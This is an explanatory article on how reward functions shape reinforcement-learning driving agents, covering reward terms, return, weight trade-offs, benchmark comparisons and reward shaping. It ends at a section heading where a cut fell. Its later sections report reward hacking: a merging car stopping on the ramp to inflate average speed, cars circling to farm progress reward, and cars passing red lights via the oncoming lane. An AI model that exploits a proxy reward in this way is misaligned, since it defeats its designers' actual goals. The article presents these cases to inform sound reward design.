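# How the reward function shapes cars trained by reinforcement learning, and why reward functions are hard to compare

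## What does a reward function tell a driving agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a number, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. In autonomous driving, the agent controls a car, nearly always a simulated one. The number comes from a reward function, a rule that researchers fix before training and that scores what has just happened on the road. For example, it might add a little for each metre of progress and subtract a lot for a collision.

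Imitation learning, the main alternative to reinforcement learning, trains a car to copy recordings of people merging, yielding and braking. Pure reinforcement learning has no such examples, so designers have to express everything they want from the car through the reward. The reward at each step is a single number that doesn't identify what the car did right or wrong, so a score of −1 could mean scraping a kerb or running a red light.

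### The learning loop

Simulated time advances in short steps, commonly a tenth of a second. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire et al., 2025) describes a typical loop in an open framework for training driving agents. At each step, the simulator holds a state, which contains the map, the traffic lights and the position of every vehicle. The agent receives an observation, which is a reduced version of that state. In one set-up, the observation includes the eight nearest objects and ten points along the route ahead, spaced five metres apart. The agent responds with an action, which consists of an acceleration and a steering command. The simulator then advances to the next state and computes the reward, and the loop repeats.

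The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In current work it is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trains cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using a policy that chooses from seven accelerations and 13 steering angles.

Training does not aim at the highest reward in the next tenth of a second. It aims at the highest return, the sum of rewards over the rest of the drive, usually with later rewards counting for less. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, give the standard definition:

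$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The effect of $\gamma$ depends on the length of a step. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses $\gamma = 0.99$ with steps of 0.1 seconds, so a reward about seven seconds ahead counts for half its value, and a collision ten seconds ahead counts for 37% of its full penalty. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same collision would count for less than 0.003%, and the car would have almost no reason to prepare for it.

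An episode is one drive from start to end. V-Max episodes last up to nine seconds, while those of Sisask and Tampuu's group last 20, 30 or 40. An episode can also end early. In V-Max, this happens when the car hits something, leaves the road or enters an intersection on red. Ending early acts as an additional penalty because the car loses all the reward it could still have collected. A real drive would continue past the time limit, though, so when time runs out, Sisask and colleagues add the network's own estimate of the reward still to come.

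Two learning algorithms come up repeatedly below. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) collects a batch of driving data with the current policy, makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how much the policy can change in each round. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past steps, trains a second network to estimate the return that follows each action, and favours actions with high estimates. It also adds a bonus for randomness so that the car keeps exploring. Both are "model-free", meaning they learn directly from experience without first learning to predict traffic. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers, more than 80% of which use model-free methods.

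Each update to the network averages over a number of recorded steps, called the mini-batch size. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses sizes from 256 to 16,384. Training also involves many random choices, such as the network's initial values and the actions it tries. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and two seeds can produce quite different drivers from the same reward function. For that reason, *CaRL* trains most of its policies five times and evaluates each trained version three times.

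### Simulators and the traffic in them

Trial and error on this scale needs more driving than anyone could safely do on a road. The two models from Tartu each trained for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor, one on 630 years' worth of driving and the other on 57.

Most of the evidence here comes from four simulators. CARLA is an open-source simulator with photorealistic towns, simulated cameras and detailed vehicle physics. nuPlan combines 1,282 hours of recorded driving from four cities with a simulator and a benchmark for driving software. Waymax replays recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and runs many of them in parallel on graphics chips. PufferDrive represents traffic as simple objects on a map instead of producing realistic images. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that this makes it about 9,000 times as fast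 as nuPlan.

A simulator also needs a traffic model, a rule that moves the other vehicles. Under log replay they repeat their recorded movements and react to nothing, so a car that brakes where the original driver did not may get hit from behind. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) does react, though only to the vehicle in front. It sets acceleration by the formula

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

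where $v$ is the current speed, $v_0$ the desired speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $s^*$ the gap needed for safety. On an empty road the vehicle accelerates at up to $a$ and eases off as it nears $v_0$, at a rate that depends on $\delta$; as the gap closes, the last term grows and the vehicle brakes. In self-play, finally, copies of the policy under training drive all or most of the cars, so the traffic changes as the policy learns.

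### Four groups of reward terms

Most driving rewards consist of several terms, each a small formula for one aspect of driving. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms in earlier work into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules.

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision. The penalty is the same for a bump in a car park and a crash at full speed, so some researchers scale it with speed, for example $-x(v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the speed and $x$ sets the overall size. Neither version penalizes a near miss. A denser alternative applies a penalty whenever the time to collision falls below a threshold. Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if both vehicles keep their present course.

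Progress terms reward a car for moving along the road. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses $\beta(s_t - s_{t-1})$, the distance gained along the lane since the last step multiplied by a constant, but only when the car is going the right way. That condition matters because, as Abouelazm and colleagues point out, rewarding speed or distance alone also rewards driving away from the destination.

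For comfort, the Tartu reward subtracts a small constant $C$ at every step in which forward or sideways acceleration exceeds 3 m/s². For traffic rules, it subtracts a separate constant when the car crosses the stop line at a red light.

Researchers use some of these terms far more often than others. The counts below show how many papers Delavari and colleagues list under each term. Most papers appear in several rows.

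| Aspect of driving | Term | Papers, of around 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collision penalty | 72 |
| Progress | Keeping to a desired speed | 59 |
| Progress | Reaching the goal | 26 |
| Progress | Distance travelled | 14 |
| Lane keeping | Distance from lane centre or path | 38 |
| Lane keeping | Heading along the lane | 31 |
| Comfort | Large or abrupt steering | 21 |
| Comfort | Jerk (rapid change in acceleration) | 4 |
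| Traffic rules | Red lights, stop signs and similar | 7 |

Lane keeping has its own row because the 2024 review classifies it under traffic rules and the 2025 review under safety. Under either classification, explicit penalties for running traffic lights and signs are rare, and so are terms for jerk. Comfort was already the neglected group in the older literature. Abouelazm's review names nine publications with no comfort term, including the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA. *Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes five terms in that paper's reward, which rewarded getting closer to the goal and gaining speed, and penalized collision damage and straying onto the sidewalk or into the opposite lane.

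Some recent reward functions are broader. The one in *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) covers all four groups. It rewards speed towards the goal and penalizes closeness to other road users, jerk and sideways acceleration, leaving the intended path, and moving near the stop line at a red light.

### From terms to a return

The terms still have to become one number. Many of the publications in the 2024 review simply add them up. Others first multiply each term by a weight:

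$$r = w_{\text{safety}}\,r_{\text{safety}} + w_{\text{progress}}\,r_{\text{progress}} + w_{\text{comfort}}\,r_{\text{comfort}} + w_{\text{rules}}\,r_{\text{rules}}$$

The weights set the exchange rate between, say, a jolt and a metre of progress, and researchers mostly choose them by hand.

Distelzweig and colleagues train one of their PufferDrive policies on the sum of the nine terms below, which together show how the reward trades one aspect of driving against another. In the formulas, $v$ is speed in metres per second, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and its lane, $d$ is the distance from the lane centre in metres, and $\Delta t$ is the step length of 0.1 seconds. The last column gives the reward, in millionths, for one uneventful step at 10 m/s with the car centred in its lane and aligned with it.

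| Term | Rule | Uneventful step (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | $+1$ within 2 m of the goal | 0 |
| Collision | $-(3 + 0.1v)$ | 0 |
| Off-road | $-3$ | 0 |
| Comfort | $-0.05$ each for forward acceleration or braking above 3 m/s², sideways acceleration above 3 m/s², and jerk above 5 m/s³ | 0 |
| Heading | $0.025\,\Delta t\,[\min(\cos\theta, 0) + \min(v\cos\theta, 0) + 0.0025(1 - \lvert\theta\rvert/90^\circ)]$ | +6.3 |
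| Lane centre | $-0.0038\,\Delta t\,[d - 0.05\,e^{0.5-d}]$ for a car facing along its lane | +31.3 |
| Speed | $0.0025\,\Delta t\cos\theta$ when driving forwards above 2.5 m/s | +250 |
| Reversing | $-0.005\,\Delta t$ | 0 |
| Time | $-0.000025\,\Delta t$ while moving | −2.5 |

Now take a drive of three steps. In the first, nothing happens, and the reward is 0.0003. In the second the car starts to brake at 4 m/s². That breaks two comfort limits, one for the braking and one for its suddenness, so the reward is −0.0997. In the third step the car is still braking, which costs another 0.05, and it arrives at its goal, for a reward of 0.9503. With a discount factor of 0.99 the return is

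$$G = 0.0003 + 0.99 \times (-0.0997) + 0.99^2 \times 0.9503 \approx 0.83$$

Suppose instead that the third step ends in a collision. The car has slowed to 9.2 m/s by then, so the penalty is 3.92, the reward for the step is −3.97, and the return is −3.99. In either case, the episode ends after the third step.

Training pushes the policy towards the first ending and away from the second, but the reward values also set some less obvious trade-offs. Arriving once is worth about 3,500 uneventful steps, or nearly six minutes of flawless driving. A single comfort violation cancels the reward from more than 17 seconds of flawless driving. The penalty for a collision at this speed is about four times the reward for arriving. These ratios follow from nine formulas and their weights, and probably no one would have picked them if asked directly.

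Some reward functions multiply terms instead of adding them. *Beyond Policy Support* starts with progress along the route in each step and multiplies it by factors for lane position, direction, speed, time to collision and similar measures. No factor falls below 0.1, so sloppy driving reduces the reward for progress but doesn't make it negative. Further deductions apply close to a collision or to the edge of the drivable area, and an actual collision replaces the whole return for a 3.2-second stretch with −5. Jaeger's group rewards the share of the route covered in a step, multiplied by factors that reduce it for lesser faults such as speeding, and ends the episode after a serious infraction.

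### Reward functions and evaluation metrics

Researchers train a driving policy with a reward function, then evaluate the trained policy with a separately defined metric. Waymax, for instance, reports how often a car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road, while nuPlan also scores the quality of the driving. Researchers can compute these metrics after a drive ends, but a reward given only then would provide the learning algorithm with very little feedback. This is one reason they add reward shaping, which is extra reward that guides learning without measuring a wanted outcome.

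The training reward and the benchmark score are separate, so they can penalize different things. The Tartu reward has no penalty for driving through a stop sign, because the map does not distinguish stop signs from the far more common yield signs. CARLA's benchmark does penalize missed stops, so a car could earn the highest possible return in training and still lose points in the test.

Some researchers align the training reward with the benchmark used to evaluate the agent. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) uses a benchmark's score, which covers safety, progress and comfort, as its training reward. Jaeger and colleagues designed their reward so that a drive with the highest possible return also gets the highest possible benchmark score.

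Many papers blur the distinction in a less helpful way, by reporting the return itself as a result. Delavari and colleagues list 54 papers that report return and 44 that report a success rate. Return can show whether training under one reward function is progressing, but it cannot rank two reward functions, because each defines its own scale. Doubling every weight in the table above would change the return from 0.83 to 1.67 for the same three steps of driving.

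## How much does the driving change when only the reward changes?

A reward function scores every possible policy by its average return over many drives. These scores rank the policies, and training searches for one near the top. Changing the reward affects the driving only by changing that ranking, so a small change to the reward may replace the top policy when a large one would not.

### Flip points

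Take an invented example with two policies. The cautious one earns 80 for progress on an average drive and crashes in 0.1% of drives. The fast one earns 100 and crashes in 1%. If each crash costs a penalty $P$, the average returns are $80 - 0.001P$ and $100 - 0.01P$. They are equal when

$$0.009P = 20, \quad \text{so} \quad P \approx 2{,}222$$

| Crash penalty | Cautious policy | Fast policy | Higher return |
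|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79.0 | 90.0 | Fast |
| 2,000 | 78.0 | 80.0 | Fast |
| 2,200 | 77.8 | 78.0 | Fast |
| 2,250 | 77.75 | 77.5 | Cautious |
| 5,000 | 75.0 | 50.0 | Cautious |

Doubling the penalty from 1,000 to 2,000 doesn't change which policy earns the most reward, but raising it by about 2%, from 2,200 to 2,250, cuts crashes by a factor of ten and progress by a fifth.

In practice the switch is less sharp, because a learning algorithm has to estimate the average returns from drives. At a penalty of 2,200, the two policies' average returns differ by 0.2, while a single crash changes the return of one drive by 2,200. Reducing the sampling error to the size of that gap would take more than a million drives with each policy. Close to a flip point, training runs with different random seeds could therefore easily produce different policies.

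Real cars can also drive in more than two ways. Suppose a third policy crashes in 0.4% of drives. If it earns 92 for progress, it has the highest return at any penalty between about 1,333 and 4,000, so raising the penalty changes the driving in two smaller jumps instead of one. If it earns only 85, it never has the highest return, because the fast policy beats it at penalties below 2,222 and the cautious policy beats it above that. A designer who wants this compromise then cannot get it by adjusting the crash penalty. In some manoeuvres, the middle option is plausibly never the best. At a junction, for example, creeping halfway out is worse than either taking a gap in the traffic or waiting for the next one.

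Rewards as simple as this one are in real use. The documentation for highway-env, a motorway simulator from the Farama Foundation, gives the typical reward as

$$R = a\,\frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}} - b \cdot \text{collision}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $a$ and $b$ are weights. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves every policy in its place, so only the ratio of $b$ to $a$ matters. The documentation adds that shifting all rewards by a constant is harmless too. That holds when all drives last equally long. If a crash ends the drive, a constant bonus at every step favours the cars that survive, and the order can change.

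Researchers who vary the weights in real reward functions find that some changes affect the driving and others make little difference. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trains a car to recover from a skid without hitting anything. With weights of 0.8 for safety, 0.2 for progress and 0.2 for auxiliary terms that help to stabilize the car, the policy succeeds in 81.8% of attempts. The researchers then changed one weight at a time and trained again. Raising the safety weight to 1.2 lowered the success rate, and they suggest this was probably because the car became too conservative in the middle of the recovery. Halving the progress weight also lowered the success rate, and halving the auxiliary weight lowered it the most. Each policy drove only 100 test episodes, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points, so small differences between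 the policies could be noise.

*Driving is a Game* (2025) reports the opposite for a planner that uses its reward to choose among 128 candidate trajectories rather than to train a policy. Changing the combination of weights had only a minor effect on its performance in a set of hard driving scenarios. Removing whole terms hurt noticeably more, and removing the progress term hurt most. Both results are compatible with the arithmetic above, because a weight can change a lot without reordering the options, and removing a term is the same as setting its weight to zero.

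### Three rewards for the same car

Charraut and colleagues used V-Max to compare three complete reward functions while holding everything else fixed. They trained every policy with SAC on the same recorded Waymo scenes, with the same observations and network. They ran three seeds per reward, each for 25 million simulated steps.

The rewards build on one another. Below, $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

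$$r^{\text{safety}} = -\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}] - \mathbb{1}[\text{off-road}] - \mathbb{1}[\text{red-light violation}]$$

$$r^{\text{navigation}} = r^{\text{safety}} - 0.6\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{off-route}] + 0.2\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{progress since last step}]$$

$$r^{\text{behaviour}} = r^{\text{navigation}} + 0.5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{comfortable}] + 0.3\cdot\max(v/v_{\text{lim}},\,1) - 0.6\cdot\mathbb{1}[v > v_{\text{lim}}]$$

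Here $v_{\text{lim}}$ is the speed limit. The speed term looks like a misprint, because it takes a maximum, which gives every speed below the limit the same reward of 0.3. Charraut's team says the term encourages driving at the limit, which would require a minimum, so the calculations below use a minimum.

The next table gives averages over three seeds, each followed by its standard deviation. Accuracy is the percentage of drives with no collision, no departure from the road and no red-light violation. Progress is the distance covered along the route as a percentage of the recorded human driver's distance, so it can exceed 100. Comfort is the percentage of drives that stay within limits on acceleration and turning. The team had already loosened these limits because most human drivers failed the original ones.

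| Reward | Accuracy | Progress | Comfort | Collisions (%) | Off-road (%) | Overall score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 96.73 ± 0.57 | 78.66 ± 3.18 | 57.24 ± 1.34 | 2.21 ± 0.29 | 0.90 ± 0.34 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |
| Navigation | 97.26 ± 0.28 | 165.46 ± 3.21 | 50.07 ± 3.23 | 1.76 ± 0.18 | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.86 ± 0.01 |
| Behaviour | 96.17 ± 0.29 | 199.84 ± 4.03 | 34.96 ± 1.81 | 2.47 ± 0.20 | 1.12 ± 0.06 | 0.83 ± 0.02 |

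Changing only the reward barely affects accuracy but greatly changes progress, so the three cars look much the same if they are compared on accuracy alone. The best and worst rewards differ by about one percentage point in accuracy, and the gap between the safety and navigation rewards is no larger than the variation between seeds. In the same amount of time, the car trained with the safety reward covers about four-fifths of the human's distance, while the car trained with the behaviour reward covers twice the human's distance.

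The navigation reward does best overall. Adding a small reward for moving along the route doubled progress without making the car less safe. The further terms in the behaviour reward increased progress again, but the car also collided and left the road more often. The formula for the behaviour reward has no term for keeping a safe distance from other vehicles, although Charraut's team says the reward encourages this.

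The extra terms also changed the relative size of the existing penalties, including the collision penalty, which is 1 in all three formulas. Under the navigation reward, a good step earns 0.2, so a collision cancels five good steps. Under the behaviour reward, a comfortable step at the speed limit earns 1, so a collision cancels only one, or a tenth of a second of driving. The main deterrent to crashing under the behaviour reward is that a crash ends the episode. With V-Max's discount factor of 0.99, a crash with 40 steps to go forfeits about 33 in future reward, compared with the penalty of 1.

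Only the behaviour reward takes comfort into account, yet it produced the least comfortable driving, with 34.96% of drives within the comfort limits against 57.24% for the safety reward. Charraut and colleagues suggest that the comfort signal is hard to learn in their set-up and that the stronger incentive to drive fast overshadows it.

The second half of that explanation needs some care, because comfort has a larger weight than speed. A comfortable step earns 0.5, and speed earns at most 0.3. One possible reason the comfort term still fails is that the formula appears to score comfort one step at a time, while the metric passes or fails the whole drive. A single jolt in an 80-step drive would then lower the reward by only 0.5 out of a possible 80 or so, but the drive would fail on comfort. A policy could therefore earn nearly all of the comfort reward and still score badly on the comfort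 metric.

The safety reward has no comfort term, and the relatively high comfort score of the policy trained with it is probably a by-product of slow driving. A policy the team trained purely by imitation shows the same pattern. It passed the comfort test in 93.32% of drives, more often than the human drivers it copied, and covered less distance than they did. The researchers attribute its score partly to human-like driving and partly to caution.

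### When the reward contains only penalties

V-Max's safety reward contains only penalties, so a parked car that nobody hits would get zero, the highest possible return. Yet the policy trained with this reward covers 79% of the distance the human drove, which is surprising compared with other results from penalties alone.

*DriveMind* (2025) compares reward methods from earlier work using identical networks and training settings. One of them only penalizes collisions. With PPO, it produced policies that drive at close to zero speed, which the researchers attribute to the lack of any positive reward for driving. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tests the same kind of reward with SAC. The collision rate was fairly low at 0.083, but the car travelled an average of only 14.18 metres per episode, compared with more than 400 metres for the paper's proposed method.

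Two features of V-Max may explain why its car keeps going. Each drive starts with one second of the human's recorded movement, so a car on a moving road is already at speed when the policy takes over, and it has only eight seconds left to drive. The surrounding vehicles also repeat their recorded movements (log replay), so stopping in traffic risks a penalized collision from behind. A reward based only on safety can therefore favor keeping up with traffic, though the same penalty could teach the car to park if there were no fast-moving traffic behind it.

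A car can still drive too cautiously when its reward includes a positive term for movement. Another reward in the *DriveMind* comparison aims at smooth driving but includes large safety penalties. The resulting driving was comfortable but often overly conservative because the penalties dominated.

### The reward compared with other design choices

Charraut and colleagues also varied other parts of the system, starting each time from the navigation policy in the table above. In one comparison, they changed which parts of the map the car observes. In another, they tested six options for the encoder, the part of the network that condenses the observation before the policy selects an action. Four are transformers, networks that learn which parts of their input to weigh most heavily. The fifth passes each kind of input through a few simple layers, and the sixth uses no separate encoding.

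| What the team varied | Options | Accuracy, lowest to highest | Progress, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | 3 | 96.17 to 97.26 | 78.66 to 199.84 |
| Map features observed | 4 | 95.99 to 97.26 | 136.67 to 173.32 |
| Encoder, transformers only | 4 | 95.94 to 97.26 | 154.88 to 165.46 |
| Encoder, all options | 6 | 69.95 to 97.26 | 87.26 to 165.46 |

Changing the encoder moved accuracy by 27 percentage points, while changing the reward moved it by one. Under the same reward, the car collided in about a quarter of its drives with no separate encoding, compared with 1.76% with the best encoder. A well-chosen reward could not make up for a network that handled the scene badly. But the reward affected progress more than any other choice in the table, including the encoder. In this set-up, the network largely determined whether the car could drive without failing, and the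 reward determined how it drove.

How far that result generalizes depends on which encoders and rewards the team tried. Two of the six encoders were weak, and among the four transformers accuracy varied by 1.3 points, about as much as it did between rewards. All three rewards penalize collisions, driving off the road and running red lights. A reward without one of those penalties might have changed accuracy much more, just as the collision-only reward in *DriveVLM-RL* left the car barely moving.

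Other choices can matter as much as the encoder. Training on nuPlan's recordings instead of Waymo's cut accuracy on Waymo scenes to 76.81%. Replacing SAC with PPO lowered the best policy's accuracy from 97.44% to 90.75%, though Charraut's team had tuned SAC much more thoroughly and says this probably explains PPO's poor result. Comparing rewards across papers that also differ in network, data or algorithm may therefore measure the effect of those differences instead.

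### What the network attends to

Two policies that fail equally often may still rely on different information. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences inside V-Max policies. The best encoder in the table above receives 280 items at every step: 200 are points on the road, 40 describe the eight nearest road users at five moments, 25 describe traffic lights, 10 mark the route ahead, and 5 describe the car itself. The encoder gives each item an attention weight, and the weights add up to 100%, so more attention to the route means less to something else.

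The study compares three policies. Two come from Charraut's team and use the safety and navigation rewards, which Benabdelouahad and colleagues call "basic" and "minimal". They trained the third themselves with a "complete" reward:

$$r^{\text{complete}} = r^{\text{navigation}} + 0.2\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{comfortable}] - 0.1\cdot\mathbb{1}[v > v_{\text{lim}}] - 0.2\cdot\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{TTC}}{1.5}\right)$$

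TTC is the time to collision in seconds. The last term is zero when a collision is at least 1.5 seconds away and grows steadily as the collision gets closer. This reward differs from V-Max's behaviour reward. It has no bonus for speed, and it penalizes near misses.

| Reward | Accuracy (three seeds) | Attention to route | Attention to road points | Scenarios analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 96.73 | 7.1% | 63.2% | 3 |
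| Navigation | 97.26 | 33.5% | 42.7% | 50 |
| Complete | 97.44 | 16.4% | 52.1% | 50 |

The accuracies are within one percentage point of each other, but attention to the route varies almost fivefold. This makes sense because the safety reward has no term for the route, so the policy gains little from route markers and relies more on the shape of the road. The navigation reward increases when the car follows the route, and its policy puts a third of its attention on the ten route markers among 280 items. Other vehicles matter more under the complete reward, and their share of attention rises from 4.2% to 5.6%.

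Benabdelouahad and colleagues also report that the complete reward creates a "vigilance prior", meaning that the policy watches other road users more closely even when no collision threatens. They report an average increase of 151% over the navigation policy, but this average includes only the 16 of 26 suitable scenarios in which the complete policy paid more attention. In the other ten, attention was the same or lower. One of the 16 pulls the average up with an increase of 564%, from a base of only 0.6% of attention. The rise from 4.2% to 5.6% across all 50 scenarios better reflects the typical size of the effect.

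The two policies sometimes respond to danger in opposite ways. In one scenario, attention to other vehicles rose with collision risk under the complete reward (a correlation of +0.61) and fell under the navigation reward (−0.39). The researchers attribute such reversals to the reward because the policies share an architecture, training data and an initial seed. However, the two cars also drive differently, so they soon face different scenes, as the researchers note when discussing vigilance.

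The study's main weakness is that it analyses the attention of only one trained policy per reward. Using the same seed gives the networks the same starting values, but their training diverges as soon as the rewards do. Measuring how much attention varies by chance would require several policies trained under the same reward. The evidence for the safety reward is even weaker, because it comes from three scenarios with 157 steps in total. Two of them ended in a crash, although the same policy type completes almost 97% of drives without failure. The 33.5% and 16.4% figures come from 50 scenarios each, so the contrast between them deserves more confidence than the 7.1%. But both figures measure attention weights, and researchers disagree about whether such weights show what a network bases its decisions on. Benabdelouahad and colleagues leave that question aside and claim only that the reward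 shapes the weights.

The attention study also gives a different penalty for leaving the route, 0.2 instead of the 0.6 in the V-Max formula above. The policies appear to be the same, because their average accuracies match to the second decimal place and the reported spreads differ only by the factor of about 1.22 that separates two common ways of calculating a standard deviation from three values. A misprint or a revision of one formula is therefore more likely than a difference in training, but anyone reproducing the navigation policy would have to check the code to see which penalty it used.

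## Why do sensible reward terms teach bad driving?

Good drivers keep to their lane, hold a steady speed and leave room around other cars because this usually gets them somewhere safely, and they make exceptions when it doesn't. If a learning agent is rewarded for the habits themselves, the reward gives it no incentive to make those exceptions.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) distinguish reward shaping from the true reward, which measures outcomes that people want, such as reaching the destination without a collision. Of the 19 publications they reviewed, 13 clearly used shaping, with rewards for staying near the lane centre, passing other vehicles, not changing lanes or steering straight. The researchers examined eight of these 13 in detail, and none separated its shaping from its true reward.

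The distinction matters once a learning algorithm strongly optimizes the total reward. If the true reward weights fuel and collisions correctly, a policy that burns more fuel to avoid a crash has made a trade that its designers would accept. A penalty for changing lanes is different, because a policy can earn more reward by driving worse, for example by staying in its lane close to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

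### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

One kind of shaping avoids this problem. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that designers can add a certain form of extra reward without changing which policy is best. The designer first chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives each state $s$ a number, for example minus the distance left to the destination. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

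$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a drive of $T$ steps, the discounted extra reward adds up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the terms for the start and end of the drive remain. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) restates the theorem with the condition that, for drives that end, the potential of every final state must be zero. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the car started. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return from that start and does not change how the policies rank.

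Suppose a car starts 100 m from its destination, its potential is minus the number of metres left, and, for simplicity, there is no discounting. If it arrives, it collects 100. If it drives 20 m forward and 20 m back, it gains 20 and loses 20. If it crashes 40 m short, it has collected 60, and the step into the crash adds another 40 because the potential jumps from −40 to zero. This seemingly absurd bonus keeps the shaping neutral by bringing the total to 100, the same as for arriving, so the collision penalty has to come from the true reward. An ordinary progress reward doesn't include this bonus, so a car that crashes late earns more than one that crashes early. The designer may want that, but the theorem no longer applies.

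The theorem also does not establish how much the shaping helps. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit depends on the agent's initial estimates of return and on the rest of the reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that, on a simulated humanoid robot, potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally but tolerated changes of scale much better than ordinary shaping did.

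Another way to limit the damage is to phase out the shaping reward during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm that does this, so that by the end the extra reward no longer affects which policy is best. Similarly, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true size as the car improves. The car could then practise without learning straight away that parking is safest.

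### Why a lane-centre bonus has no such guarantee

Now suppose a car earns 0.1 for every step it spends near the centre of its lane. These rewards add up without cancelling, so the total depends on how long the drive takes and what the car does along the way.

If a car earns 0.1 per step and 5 for arriving, and the simulator runs ten steps a second, a 20-second drive collects 25 and a 40-second drive collects 45. Discounting at 0.99 per step narrows the gap to 9.3 against 9.9, but the slower drive still earns more. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that repeated bonuses can favour longer drives or a delayed ending. A penalty at every step favours shorter drives because they collect less of it, even if they end in a crash.

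The bonus also discourages useful manoeuvres. A car that pulls out for three seconds to pass a parked van loses 3, while a car that waits behind the van loses nothing. With a potential of minus the distance from the lane centre in metres, the car would lose 0.99 when it pulled out by one metre, then gain 0.01 for each step it stayed out and 1 for returning. After discounting, these amounts cancel exactly. The potential would still give the car a hint about where lanes are, but it could not make waiting behind the van the better choice.

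Knox and colleagues found an example in work on a racing game. The developers acknowledged that their cars did not take the best line, partly because the reward led the cars to always try to stay in the middle of the track.

### How the terms go wrong

Sometimes a reward term measures something that usually, but not always, goes along with the goal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies to control cars joining a highway from an on-ramp, among simulated drivers that followed IDM. The goal was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

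In an invented example, if one car merges and all 20 cars then travel at 24 m/s, the average speed is 24 m/s. If it stops instead and the other 19 travel at 28 m/s, the average is 26.6 m/s, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination. Pan and colleagues report that the flawed and true rewards in their tests were mostly strongly correlated, so a designer who compared the two on ordinary drives might well have seen nothing wrong. Their result also means that a reward that works with a small network may fail with a better one. Researchers still use this merging task to test remedies, as in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

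Another problem is that a car may keep collecting a repeatable bonus instead of reaching its goal. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that drives in circles, earning reward for progress on each lap. This can happen when the car is rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalised for moving away from it. Knox and colleagues found no loophole this blatant in published driving work, perhaps because designers adjust their rewards by trial and error and would notice such behaviour. Subtler loopholes do survive. In the Tartu study, for example, cars passed red lights by using the oncoming lane.

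Terms that are reasonable separately can also teach bad driving when they are added together. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) trains cars in CARLA with a weighted sum of many terms. At each step, the car gains up to 25 for progress, loses 22.5 if it is 1.5 m or more from its planned path, and loses another 20 if it is in the wrong lane. A car that swings into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle would therefore lose at least 17.5 per step, and after 29 such steps it would have lost more than the 500 it loses for a collision. This conflict doesn't arise on an empty road. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a milder case, in which a lane-centre reward helps a car learn quickly to stay on the road but, combined with safety terms, can leave it following a slow vehicle indefinitely.

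If the designer forgets a term, the reward gives the policy no direct incentive to behave well in that respect. For example, a car rewarded for progress but not for passenger comfort may accelerate and brake hard. Other terms sometimes partly make up for the missing one. The Tartu cars had no reward for stopping at stop signs, but the collision penalty taught them to give way most of the time, though not to obey the sign. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them the car had nobody to yield to, and in another 24% it yielded but stopped before or after the sign.

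Finally, even when good driving earns the most reward, the learning algorithm can get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that earns more than any slightly different policy but less than some very different one. For a car, the usual local optimum is not driving at all. One of the best-known CARLA rewards shows how this happens.

### The Roach reward and the green lights

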